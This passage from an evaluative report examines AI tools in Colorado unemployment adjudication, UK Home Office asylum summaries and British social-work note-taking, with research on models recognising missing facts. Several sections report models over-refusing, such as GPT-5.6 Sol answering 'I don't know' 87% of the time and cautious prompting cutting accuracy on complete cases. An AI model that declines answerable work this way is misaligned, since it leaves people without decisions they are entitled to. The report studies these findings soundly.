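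All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time, so the evidence was mixed even in self-reports, which are the source of many of the time savings claimed in the British trials of office assistants. Editing a draft may be more pleasant than searching a spreadsheet for questions, even if it takes as long. That would benefit staff, but workers would wait just as long for a decision.

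Magesh and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance. Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest, and reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators had worked on to the model's own. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles experiment, which used planted errors. The most serious fault in a questionnaire is an omission, such as not asking the worker why she expected to be dismissed. If an adjudicator reworded every question but missed that omission, the draft would still count as edited.

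### Why a before-and-after comparison would have misled

The model did fairly well on its own when tested against the historical questionnaires, but it produced no detectable improvement when adjudicators used it. The reviewers' other comparisons help explain why.

| Drafts compared | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool and adjudicator without | 750 | No clear preference |
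| Model alone and historical questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31% |
| Adjudicator without tool and historical questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% |
| Adjudicator with tool and model alone | 202 | Clear preference for adjudicator with tool |

Adjudicators working without the tool also beat the historical record, by a slightly wider margin than the model did. The evidence for their lead is also stronger. If reviewers had no real preference, a gap as large as the model's would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

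Magesh and colleagues give three possible explanations. The participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, since the agency did not choose them at random. They also worked in easier conditions, with no backlog and all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect).

The trial can't separate these explanations, but they would mean different things for an agency. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might still help their less skilled colleagues. If the improvement came from the single screen, the agency could get it without a language model. A Hawthorne effect would probably fade once the researchers left.

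Unaided adjudicators led the historical record by 30 percentage points, the same gain as with the tool, so the tool deserved no credit for it. Colorado would have missed this if it had given all eight adjudicators the tool every week and compared their work only with the old files. Reviewers would presumably have preferred the new questionnaires by a wide margin, the staff would have said they liked the tool, and the agency would have had every reason to buy it.

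For this reason, the British government's guide *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* ranks before-and-after studies without a comparison group among the weakest designs. The government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to consider random assignment first, which is often easier with software because an agency can control who has access and when.

Evidence in this field often comes from before-and-after comparisons. Wisconsin used a machine-learning tool to help clear a backlog of unemployment claims, and a senior official said "it made no mistakes". The tool released some claims that were on hold because their eligibility was unverified, and left the others for staff. Ho and colleagues estimate very roughly that it removed only 22.5% of the holds lifted during its six months of use, when the state had also hired more than 1,300 people. State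 auditors found projected weekly error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%. In StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026), officials say AI has cut the time adjudicators spend researching policy, which previously meant navigating a 470-page manual. That may well be true, but Colorado's result is a good reason to check it against a control group.

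Even accounts of the Colorado trial can obscure its result. The project won a national award for public-sector AI, and according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the organisers singled out its commitment to evidence and evaluation. That praise seems deserved. But Arnold Ventures' *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by one of the project's funders, refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial timed only the drafting of questions and found no significant time saving.

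Because the control group worked in ideal conditions, the trial doesn't show what the tool would do for a tired adjudicator with a backlog. Magesh and colleagues argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably help when claims surge and agencies hire many beginners. That comparison is too generous to the model, because reviewers favoured the unaided participants over the model alone. The tool could still help beginners, but nobody has tested that. The agency could do so by giving the tool to a random half of its next group of recruits.

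### Consistency between adjudicators

If adjudicators ask different questions about the same claim, a worker's benefits may depend on which adjudicator handles it. The trial produced some evidence that the tool narrows such differences. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they might have missed, while five said it rarely or sometimes did. Those two asked 1.1 more questions per claim with the tool, and in 96 comparisons reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to unaided ones. Their questionnaires were clearly worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it.

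The 96 comparisons are good evidence that these two people wrote better questions with the tool, but very weak evidence of how many other adjudicators would improve. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by a survey they took after using the tool, and people whose work had improved may have been more likely to say that it helped. The paper suggests that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators. But the survey answer used to form the groups was about finding topics, not experience, and the paper describes all eight participants as relatively experienced.

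The trial's design would allow a more direct test, because each claim went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. Researchers could check whether the topics covered by the two assisted adjudicators overlapped more than those covered by the two unaided ones. More overlap would not prove greater accuracy, because adjudicators who rely on the same model may omit the same question.

### Models that decide before the facts are in

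Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Labor, initially hoped that a model could separate simple claims from those that need more facts, but the finished tool left that judgement to the adjudicator. Other states have gone further. Nevada planned a tool with Google that would analyse the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and recommend a decision, according to Ho and colleagues. It reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials say that a person reviews every decision, but in five minutes a reviewer could easily miss that the record lacks a necessary fact.

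Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether models detect such gaps. With access to Colorado's training materials, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment law and withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of them. The correct response to these was that the case was inconclusive. In one example, a worker quits within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the going rate is $32 to $38. The claim looks strong, but under the state's rules the worker must also have objected to the cut, and the description doesn't mention an objection.

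The researchers gave four AI systems the same statutes and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation. The systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but on average they recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones as inconclusive. They mostly did worst when a single fact was missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ruled the worker ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Wrong rulings can leave unemployed people without income or, if a claim was mistakenly approved, in debt to the state.

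The standard prompt probably made the results worse, because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case could be inconclusive. When the researchers added instructions to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, all three models they retested recognised more gaps. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 went from recognising 30% of them to 90%, but it also became too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

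The researchers' remedy is SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists). The system first retrieves the relevant law and guidance, and a model turns them into a checklist of what the adjudicator must establish. In a separate step, a model compares each item with the facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. The system then reviews those marks and assesses whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. If so, it withholds a decision and lists the missing facts. Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When the model did all the checking in one pass, its score on incomplete cases fell to 75%.

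Afane and colleagues argue that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in real work, because adjudicators in the Colorado trial sought more facts in 87% of claims. A simple calculation from their results, shown in the last column below, supports this for only some systems.

| System | Complete cases | Missing facts | Overall, if 87% lack facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% | 18% |
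| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% | 37% |
| Sonnet 4.5, added instructions | 90% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT 5.2, added instructions | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

SPEC's lead over the cautious version of GPT 5.2 shrinks to two points, from nine in the original test. A program that answered "inconclusive" every time would also score 87%, but it would delay every claim that was ready for a decision. An agency should therefore judge the systems on the two kinds of case separately, and by that standard SPEC is clearly the best of them.

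SPEC's scores may still overstate how well it works. The same team devised the method and the test, and the test's missing facts were completely absent, whereas facts in real files are often ambiguous or disputed. The researchers also didn't test SPEC with adjudicators. The list of gaps may be its most useful output for them, because it could supply topics for a question-drafting tool like Colorado's. Those topics would come from the legal requirements, so they might include something experienced adjudicators habitually forget to ask about.

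### What newer models might change

Developers have released stronger models since both studies, but stronger models aren't necessarily better at recognising missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify that information was missing, but often failed to stop there. The paper proposes rewarding efficient reasoning during training.

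Some newer models decline to answer too often instead. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models correctly reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of 36 attempts at unanswerable questions. But three models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family also reported insufficient evidence in 30% to 43% of attempts at one group of answerable questions. *FinCutBench* (2026) found a similar problem with finance questions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to answer "I don't know", it did so 87% of the time, and its overall accuracy fell from 42% to under 10%.

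A model that often declines to answer may not be responding to something missing from the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the correct answer among the options, the models declined between 0% and 63% of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, those rates rose by only five percentage points on average. The tests didn't involve benefits law, so they can't predict how a model would handle a claim in Colorado. But they suggest that an agency should repeat its own test, with both complete and incomplete claims, whenever it changes models.

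A stronger open-weight model would probably help with drafting questions. It could run inside the same secure environment and write drafts that need less editing, which might increase the time saved from 4 seconds to a worthwhile amount. Adjudicators would still have to decide which details matter in a difficult case and then wait for the worker and the employer to reply.

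## Asylum decisions in the United Kingdom: interview summaries and policy search

In Colorado, adjudicators could compare each drafted question with a short file on the same screen. Caseworkers who decide asylum claims at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, get summaries of the evidence itself. A caseworker who relies on a summary may never learn what it left out. If a caseworker wrongly refuses protection and no appeal corrects the mistake, the Home Office may send someone back to a country where they face persecution.

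### What each tool reads and writes

Before granting refugee status, a caseworker has to establish that the claimant fears persecution because of a characteristic such as religion or political opinion, and that persecution is reasonably likely if they return. Most of the evidence on the first point comes from an interview, and much of it on the second comes from research on the country. The Home Office has a tool for each kind of evidence.

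The Asylum Case Summarisation tool produces short summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker deciding the claim may not have conducted the interview, so the summary may remind them of the case or introduce them to it. The pilot version did not include references to the transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the designers left them out to keep the tool simple.

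Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask how the police in a certain country treat gay men, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant country policy notes, which the Home Office writes and publishes. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. Caseworkers use the tool to prepare for interviews and write decisions, and they are also supposed to open the full note. But Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the notes are themselves summaries and that the Home Office is slow to update them. An accurate summary of a note can therefore still give a caseworker wrong information about the country.

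Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, has done most of the research on these tools from outside government. It spent six months gathering ministers' answers and freedom of information replies with the help of two members of Parliament. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, identifies the model in both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service.

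The Home Office piloted both tools between May and December 2024. It gave policy search to all its asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and interview summaries from April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, wrote in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the summaries became operational on 27 April. But in another answer, dated 28 April, Norris wrote that they were not yet in operation.

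### The 2024 pilots

In each pilot, caseworkers logged their own cases and times, and a comparison group in the same units worked without the tool.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
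| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |

The 23 minutes saved are 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review takes about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. For policy search, about 12 of the 37 minutes saved came before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision.

These savings are far larger than the 4 seconds in Colorado, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Home Office chose units that were available, and its evaluation doesn't mention assigning staff at random. With only 15 people in a comparison group, a few slow readers could explain much of a 23-minute gap. In the policy search pilot, the two groups' cases had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so differences between cases are less likely to explain the saving. The evaluation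 doesn't report a similar comparison of cases for the summaries.

The survey results for summaries come from only 26 people, because the Home Office excluded the second survey, which received only six replies. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it contained the right amount of information. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often repeat, were six people. The 5% who lacked confidence in policy search were two people. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the summaries said they contained incorrect information. If this is right, the specialists who checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it missed some errors.

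To measure quality, reviewers scored a sample of decisions using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without each tool. In the summaries pilot, none of the reasons they recorded for not upholding a decision concerned the tool. A legal opinion from March 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, objects that the reviews merely compared outcomes. That looks like a misreading, because Calibre scores depend on the number and seriousness of errors in the casework, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) by John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration.

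The sample size, which the Home Office doesn't give, is a bigger problem. If reviewers had checked all 429 cases in the summaries pilot and found about half satisfactory, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in either direction. The summaries could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse without the reviewers detecting it.

Matching the comparison group is also a low standard, because by Tuckett's count only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. Most of the unsatisfactory decisions probably had the right outcome, but reviewers considered 6% of all sampled decisions both unsatisfactory and wrong in their outcome.

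### What the pilots did not test

In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers used it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This protected claimants, but the pilot therefore covered only decisions made with summaries that a specialist had approved. For the earlier break-even formula, it provides some information about *c*, officials' accuracy when the output is good, and almost none about *w*, their accuracy when it is bad.

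Withdrawing the faulty summaries may also have inflated the time saving. If the model failed more often on long or confusing interviews, the cases left in the test group would have been quicker to review anyway. The 23-minute saving also appears to leave out the time the specialists spent checking the summaries.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, 11 for the summaries and 10 for policy search. None of the 11 felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary omitted it wouldn't know to report it. In Los Angeles, caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, which is another reason to give self-reports little weight. The Home Office also argues that the summary could not influence decisions because it replaces no stage of the process. But that is only what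 the rules require, and caseworkers could still rely on the summary too much in practice.

### Checks since the rollout

Specialists now check a sample of summaries instead of reading every one before a caseworker does. The Home Office disclosed the results in 2026 in reply to a freedom of information request. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). Open Rights Group's October report relies on the same sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

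That leaves 19 summaries, which neither account explains. The Home Office sends summaries to a second review if they fail or if the first specialist flags them, so the specialist probably flagged these 19 without failing them. In that case, 64 summaries should have gone to a second review. The Home Office gave results for only 56, of which 30 failed, so the other eight may not have been reviewed again yet.

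The first specialists failed 22% of the sample, and the second reviewers failed 15%, or 19% if all eight outstanding summaries also failed. Illingworth writes that the 30 "failed again", but some of them may only have been flagged the first time. Specialists evidently disagree about what makes a summary unfit for use. If the explanation above is right, the second reviewers overturned at least seven of the original failures, since they passed 26 summaries and no more than 19 of those had only been flagged.

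Open Rights Group, quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, describes both rates as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but the pilot used different criteria. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails if the specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. Some accurate but badly organised summaries that fail now might have been kept in the pilot, and some readable summaries withdrawn in the pilot for an important omission might now pass. The later sample also covers other units and cases, and possibly another version of the tool.

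The comparison with 9% therefore can't show whether the tool has become worse. Still, a failure rate of 15% to 22% is a serious problem, because caseworkers were presumably using these summaries. The rate also differs from the official account. When asked in April 2026 about the tools' error rates, Norris cited only the pilot figures, and by October the Home Office had not published any of the later results unprompted.

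Open Rights Group also states that the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This percentage is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The calculation divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, the number of cases the Home Office would handle in four months at an average of 17,515 a month. Not every case would have produced a summary in that period.

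A different estimate gives a larger share. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports 160,077 asylum outcomes in 2025, or about 135,000 without withdrawn claims and administrative outcomes. At that rate, caseworkers would have decided about 34,000 claims in the three months after 27 April, and 203 would be 0.6% of them. Open Rights Group found that decisions fell in 2026, so the share could be about 1%. All these figures are rough, partly because the outcomes may include family members who had no interview of their own.

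If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the first-review failure rate is about 22%, give or take six points, whether the tool wrote 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking such a small share does almost nothing to protect individual claimants, because no specialist would examine about 99% of the faulty summaries.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, the tool would produce seven bad summaries in fewer than 50 cases. The Home Office therefore can't rely on the inbox to find bad summaries. The number of reports doesn't show how many faults caseworkers miss, because they may notice some and not report them.

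The Home Office could test the effect of the failed summaries by giving some caseworkers a transcript with its failed summary and others the same transcript alone, then comparing their decisions. This would measure the harm from the tool's actual errors, which the pilot did not measure.

### How an omission can pass

Specialists mark each summary against five criteria. For one of them, relevance, they check whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that a poor relevance score cannot make a summary fail. An omission could still lead to a fail if the specialist decided that it made the summary useless for understanding the case. But the rules don't require that conclusion, and a summary can describe a case clearly while leaving out the fact that should decide it.

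A man might say early in his asylum interview that he fears the police because he joined a protest, then mention thirty pages later in the transcript that officers also questioned him about his boyfriend. A summary that described only the protest would be accurate, readable and useful for orientation. But a caseworker who relied on it might refuse the claim because the man was not a prominent activist, without considering whether he was at risk as a gay man. The caseworker would probably also ask the policy search tool only about protesters, not gay men. The tool's answer could be correct and still make the refusal look better supported than it was.

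The legal opinion cites research on several weaknesses of language models that could lead to omissions like this. Models can focus too much on the beginning and end of a long text and lose information in the middle. They also struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning, which may be common when a frightened person describes abuse through an interpreter. They can be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. This research dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns other texts, so it doesn't provide an error rate for the Home Office's tool. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably do better, but the Home Office would have to test them on asylum interviews to know.

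The Home Office could improve its present checks without changing the model. A specialist who reads the summary first may judge the transcript by what the summary emphasises. Specialists could instead list the important facts from the transcript before opening the summary, then count how many are missing. The Home Office could treat any omission that might change a decision as a failure. This is possible because a full transcript exists, which may not be the case for AI-written social work notes.

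The list would still depend on a good interview, because a summary cannot include facts that the interview never brought out. Tuckett found that many interviews were not good. Inspectors saw caseworkers fail to explore important facts and ask claimants to limit their answers, and the Home Office's own reviewers recorded time pressure as the reason.

### Saving time while reading everything

Ministers say that the summaries save 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. According to the legal opinion, these claims are hard to reconcile, because a caseworker who must read the whole transcript to check the summary saves little time. Illingworth makes the same objection more strongly, because the Home Office measured the saving in the time staff took to review transcripts.

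The two claims can both be true. Reviewing a transcript includes rereading parts of it, taking notes and looking for particular statements, and a summary could shorten this work. The pilot's times are consistent with that explanation. If a page has 250 words and a caseworker reads 250 words a minute, a 50-page transcript takes 50 minutes to read. Caseworkers with a summary spent about that long, 49 minutes. The comparison group spent 72 minutes, which would have allowed one full reading and another 22 minutes of work.

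But caseworkers could also have saved this time by skimming, and the pilot does not show which explanation is right. The summaries lacked page references, which could have saved time by taking caseworkers straight to the relevant passage. Caseworkers had to search the transcript instead, and some users in the pilot said they saved little time for this reason. That makes it more likely that those who saved a lot of time read less, although a summary could also help someone follow a long interview more quickly.

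Norris's answer that caseworkers must read all evidence before deciding a claim is important, but it describes only what they are told to do. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) notes that nothing requires them to check the AI output against the original. A caseworker could read the transcript as instructed and still miss that the summary had changed a date. They could also skim every page because the summary seemed to have covered it.

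The Home Office's other safeguard is a routine quality check, in which reviewers assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents supporting a claim. According to Tuckett, the target is to sample 2% of decisions. Reviewers check the decision, and Anna Turley, the minister who succeeded Norris, confirmed that they don't check the summary. A reviewer might still catch an overlooked fact by reading the transcript carefully. But in the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers checked the work of the technical specialists who do these reviews and found only 38% of their assessments of decisions satisfactory.

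The legal opinion proposes an audit trail that records whether caseworkers have considered the source material. Logs of the pages they opened would help, especially if the Home Office compared them with the length of the transcript, but the logs would show only what was on the screen. The opinion also suggests replacing the summary with an index that lists, for example, every paragraph in which the claimant describes torture. Like a summary, an index could omit a passage, but caseworkers would have to read the claimant's own words to use it.

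So far, the claimed savings have not produced visibly faster decisions. According to Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the tools slowed decisions, because the Home Office may also have had fewer staff or harder cases. But ministers can't use the pilot to show that the asylum system now works faster, and according to the evaluation, assessing value for money would require a larger sample.

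### What the borders inspector found

Tuckett's inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the summaries went live but around the time policy search reached every unit. It found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. Managers said few staff knew about the tool because its rollout had clashed with that of Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that the Home Office does not permit in asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both interviews and decisions. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents.

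In a survey for the inspection, 95 of 252 decision-makers said they had used policy search, and 38 had used other AI tools. Among those who gave an opinion on accuracy, about half agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information. Of those who answered on productivity, 40% agreed that the tools had helped and 28% disagreed. These answers cover all AI tools, so they don't directly contradict the 37-minute saving in the pilot, but they suggest that the saving was not obvious to many staff in ordinary work.

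The inspection also describes conditions in which over-reliance seems likely. Of the decision-makers surveyed, 84% thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and 86% thought their targets were at the wrong level. Between April 2024 and May 2025, staff left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. New caseworkers with targets to meet have a strong reason to accept a convenient summary, and little experience to help them judge whether it is right.

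The Home Office has never published an error rate for policy search. In the pilot, users said 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references, but users can't easily tell whether an answer has left out part of a note they haven't read. The legal opinion assumes that this tool, like the summaries, lacks references to its sources. The pilot results suggest that it does provide them, which would make its answers easier to check.

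Regular testing is the obvious way to find the error rate, particularly as the notes change. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the tool with the team that writes the country notes. He also said caseworkers had received comprehensive training, although the department had no standard operating procedure for using the tool. By August, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The Home Office may have decided that the tool worked well enough, but nobody outside the department can judge whether it does without published results.

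### Telling claimants and letting them correct the summary

Claimants can obtain and correct the transcript of their interview, but they cannot see the AI summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that one exists. The lawyers who wrote the March 2026 opinion consider this probably unlawful. They argue that procedural fairness entitles claimants to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claim, and to receive the output. They think claimants and their advisers should get it before the decision, while they can still point out mistakes.

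Interview summaries contain personal data, often about torture, sexuality or religion. The opinion also concludes that the Home Office breaches data protection law if it produces inaccurate summaries, fails to explain its use of AI, or denies claimants the access they need to correct their summaries. It warns that a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary may ignore relevant evidence or base the decision on a factual error, either of which could make the decision unlawful.

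A campaigning organisation commissioned this legal opinion, and no court has ruled on its arguments. The European Union's rules on high-risk AI systems do not bind the Home Office, so the opinion relies on general British law, human rights obligations and the government's own guidance on AI.

The Home Office has replied that adding AI did not change its practice towards claimants. Norris wrote that it did not release details of its processes or tools before AI was added, and still does not. In August 2026, Turley confirmed that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". The Home Office maintains that the tools only assist a person who reads the evidence and makes the decision.

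The disagreement largely depends on how caseworkers use the summaries. If they read the whole transcript and treat the summary as a reminder, it resembles the private notes caseworkers have always made, and letting claimants correct the transcript might be enough protection. If they rely on the summary instead of reading parts of the transcript, a claimant can correct the transcript and still receive a decision based on an uncorrected summary. The Home Office hasn't collected the evidence needed to show how caseworkers use the summaries, which weakens its case for keeping them private.

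Showing claimants the summaries of their interviews would be useful because they know what they said and are well placed to notice an omission. The Home Office could send the summary with the transcript, leaving time to correct both. But claimants without a lawyer or good English might need help to check it, and some would dispute reasonable choices about what to include. Caseworkers might also trust a summary more once the claimant had raised no objection, even if the claimant had never read it. The Home Office would therefore still need to do its own checks.

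Norris wrote that Home Office analysts planned further evaluations "in due course", and said in another answer that the department intended to publish an updated equality impact assessment once both tools were in operation. It had not decided whether to publish the tools' data protection impact assessments. By October it had published no evaluation of either rollout. It had no plans for an independent audit because it considered the tools still to be in early deployment.

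Outsiders have few ways to obtain the missing information. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, allowed the Home Office to withhold material about the evaluation of its pilots. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) accepts two grounds for the refusal: that the material related to the formulation of government policy, and that someone had provided information in confidence. Open Rights Group has asked for the tools to be suspended and for the borders inspector to examine them. Suspension would stop new errors from the tools, but caseworkers would return to a system in which barely half of sampled decisions were satisfactory. If the Home Office keeps the tools, restoring the pilot's check of every summary would protect claimants most directly, although the specialists' time might use up much of the 23 minutes.

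## Social work: AI-written case notes and risk scores

British social workers make some decisions about care themselves and advise managers and courts on others. Many now use an AI tool that records a visit and drafts the case note. The note is often kept longer than the recording, so there may be no transcript to check it against. The Home Office, by contrast, keeps a transcript of each asylum interview, so a claimant's lawyer can check what the claimant said even if the AI summary is wrong.

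### From a visit to a case note

The best-known of these tools is Magic Notes, made by Beam. It was in use at 85 British councils by February 2025, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. In Newcastle City Council's published description, the social worker asks for consent and records the conversation on a council device. One model transcribes the speech, and an OpenAI language model summarises it. The social worker corrects the draft and pastes it into the council's case management system, where it becomes the official note. Staff use the note to plan care, carry out assessments and decide on follow-up.

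The transcription model can get a name wrong, and the summary model can add something nobody said or leave out something important. Beam reports that its transcription is 98% accurate. If that means 98% of words, an hour's conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 180 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, though a missing "not" could matter a great deal. Newcastle recognises that errors may be more of a risk for people with strong accents or atypical language, and an average can hide this. The 98% figure also covers only the transcript, not the summary, which is what usually goes on file.

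Beam deletes its data after 120 days at most. Its Magic Notes leaflet for the people it records says that the social worker has access for about eight weeks before permanent deletion. Unless the social worker also saves the transcript, anyone who reads the file a year later has only the note. If the note wrongly said that a mother had talked about suicide, a new social worker would read that before meeting her, and a court might consider it when deciding where her children should live. They could check it only by asking her, and they might not believe a denial.

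### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

A false statement about suicide appeared in one social worker's draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published the case in February 2026 in *Scribe and Prejudice?*. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used transcription tools, but also with senior managers and experts on the technology. The interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English organisation that advises on care law.

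Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose AI-written notes referred to suicidal thoughts, though the client had "at no point" mentioned them. The social worker caught the error before it reached the file. But one interviewee had seen a child's file with the wrong names in it and an irrelevant passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly.

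Oliver Bruff, who worked on the study, gave further examples at a webinar recorded in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Some drafts dwelt on the weather or a pet when the social worker wanted to focus on parents whose arguments were distressing their child. One social worker described the language her tool used about children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

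Some social workers skimmed the AI draft for two minutes and pasted it in, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported AI errors in their own records, but some had seen apparent errors in the records of colleagues, who presumably wouldn't have reported any either.

Many of the people interviewed reported substantial benefits. One said the tool had halved their workload, and another had stopped turning on the laptop at weekends. Several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. Tired social workers who write up visits from memory also make mistakes, and the study can't show whether the AI drafts contain more errors than the notes they replaced. Because it relied on interviews, it provides good evidence that serious errors occur but no estimate of how often.

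Employers disagree about where the tools are safe to use. Bruff said that some councils had banned them from statutory work (the assessments and procedures the law requires), while others used them wherever they could. Some police forces did not allow them in meetings with social workers and children because of concerns about accuracy.

### What councils measure

Councils have mostly measured time saved. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* reports that administrative time fell by 63% in a 2024 trial with 19 social workers and one support officer, covering 184 meetings. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners in a pilot with 20 staff reported saving about 11 hours a week. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that the government's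 tool, Minute, had more than 400 users in 22 councils, some of whom said it halved their note-taking time. These are staff estimates or comparisons with earlier work, with no control group as in Colorado.

Community Care reports that Swindon's follow-up notes went from four hours to an hour and a half, which is close to the 63% reduction. But the assessment conversation also went from 90 minutes to 35, and that drop needs more explanation. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said at the CELCIS webinar that taking notes by hand could take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. Even at 40%, removing the note-taking would leave 54 minutes of conversation. Swindon's social workers may have counted some typing as part of the assessment, or they may have asked fewer questions. If they asked fewer questions, the saving would have come partly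 from learning less about the person, and even a perfect transcript would not show what they had missed.

Beam, which supplies the tool, commissioned and paid for an evaluation by two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff in three councils, who gave the tool an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. They also interviewed 11 practitioners. One said the summary could add details that nobody had discussed, and another complained that it was "almost making professional judgements".

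Beam and the councils answer such concerns mainly by pointing to human review. Newcastle tells staff to correct errors and omissions before they paste in a note. Morgan said that staff in Dumfries and Galloway must edit every note and take ownership of it, and he compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a built-in typist. That comparison suits the transcript better than the summary, because a typist doesn't choose which parts of a conversation to keep or infer that a client is suicidal.

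Morgan's managers also check that notes are personal to the family and don't look AI-written. Families deserve notes that are specific to them, but this check could remove stylistic signs of AI use without correcting any factual errors. It also works against Bruff's suggestion that courts and other decision-makers should be able to identify AI-assisted records more easily. A label in the file would let them do so however well the social worker had edited the prose.

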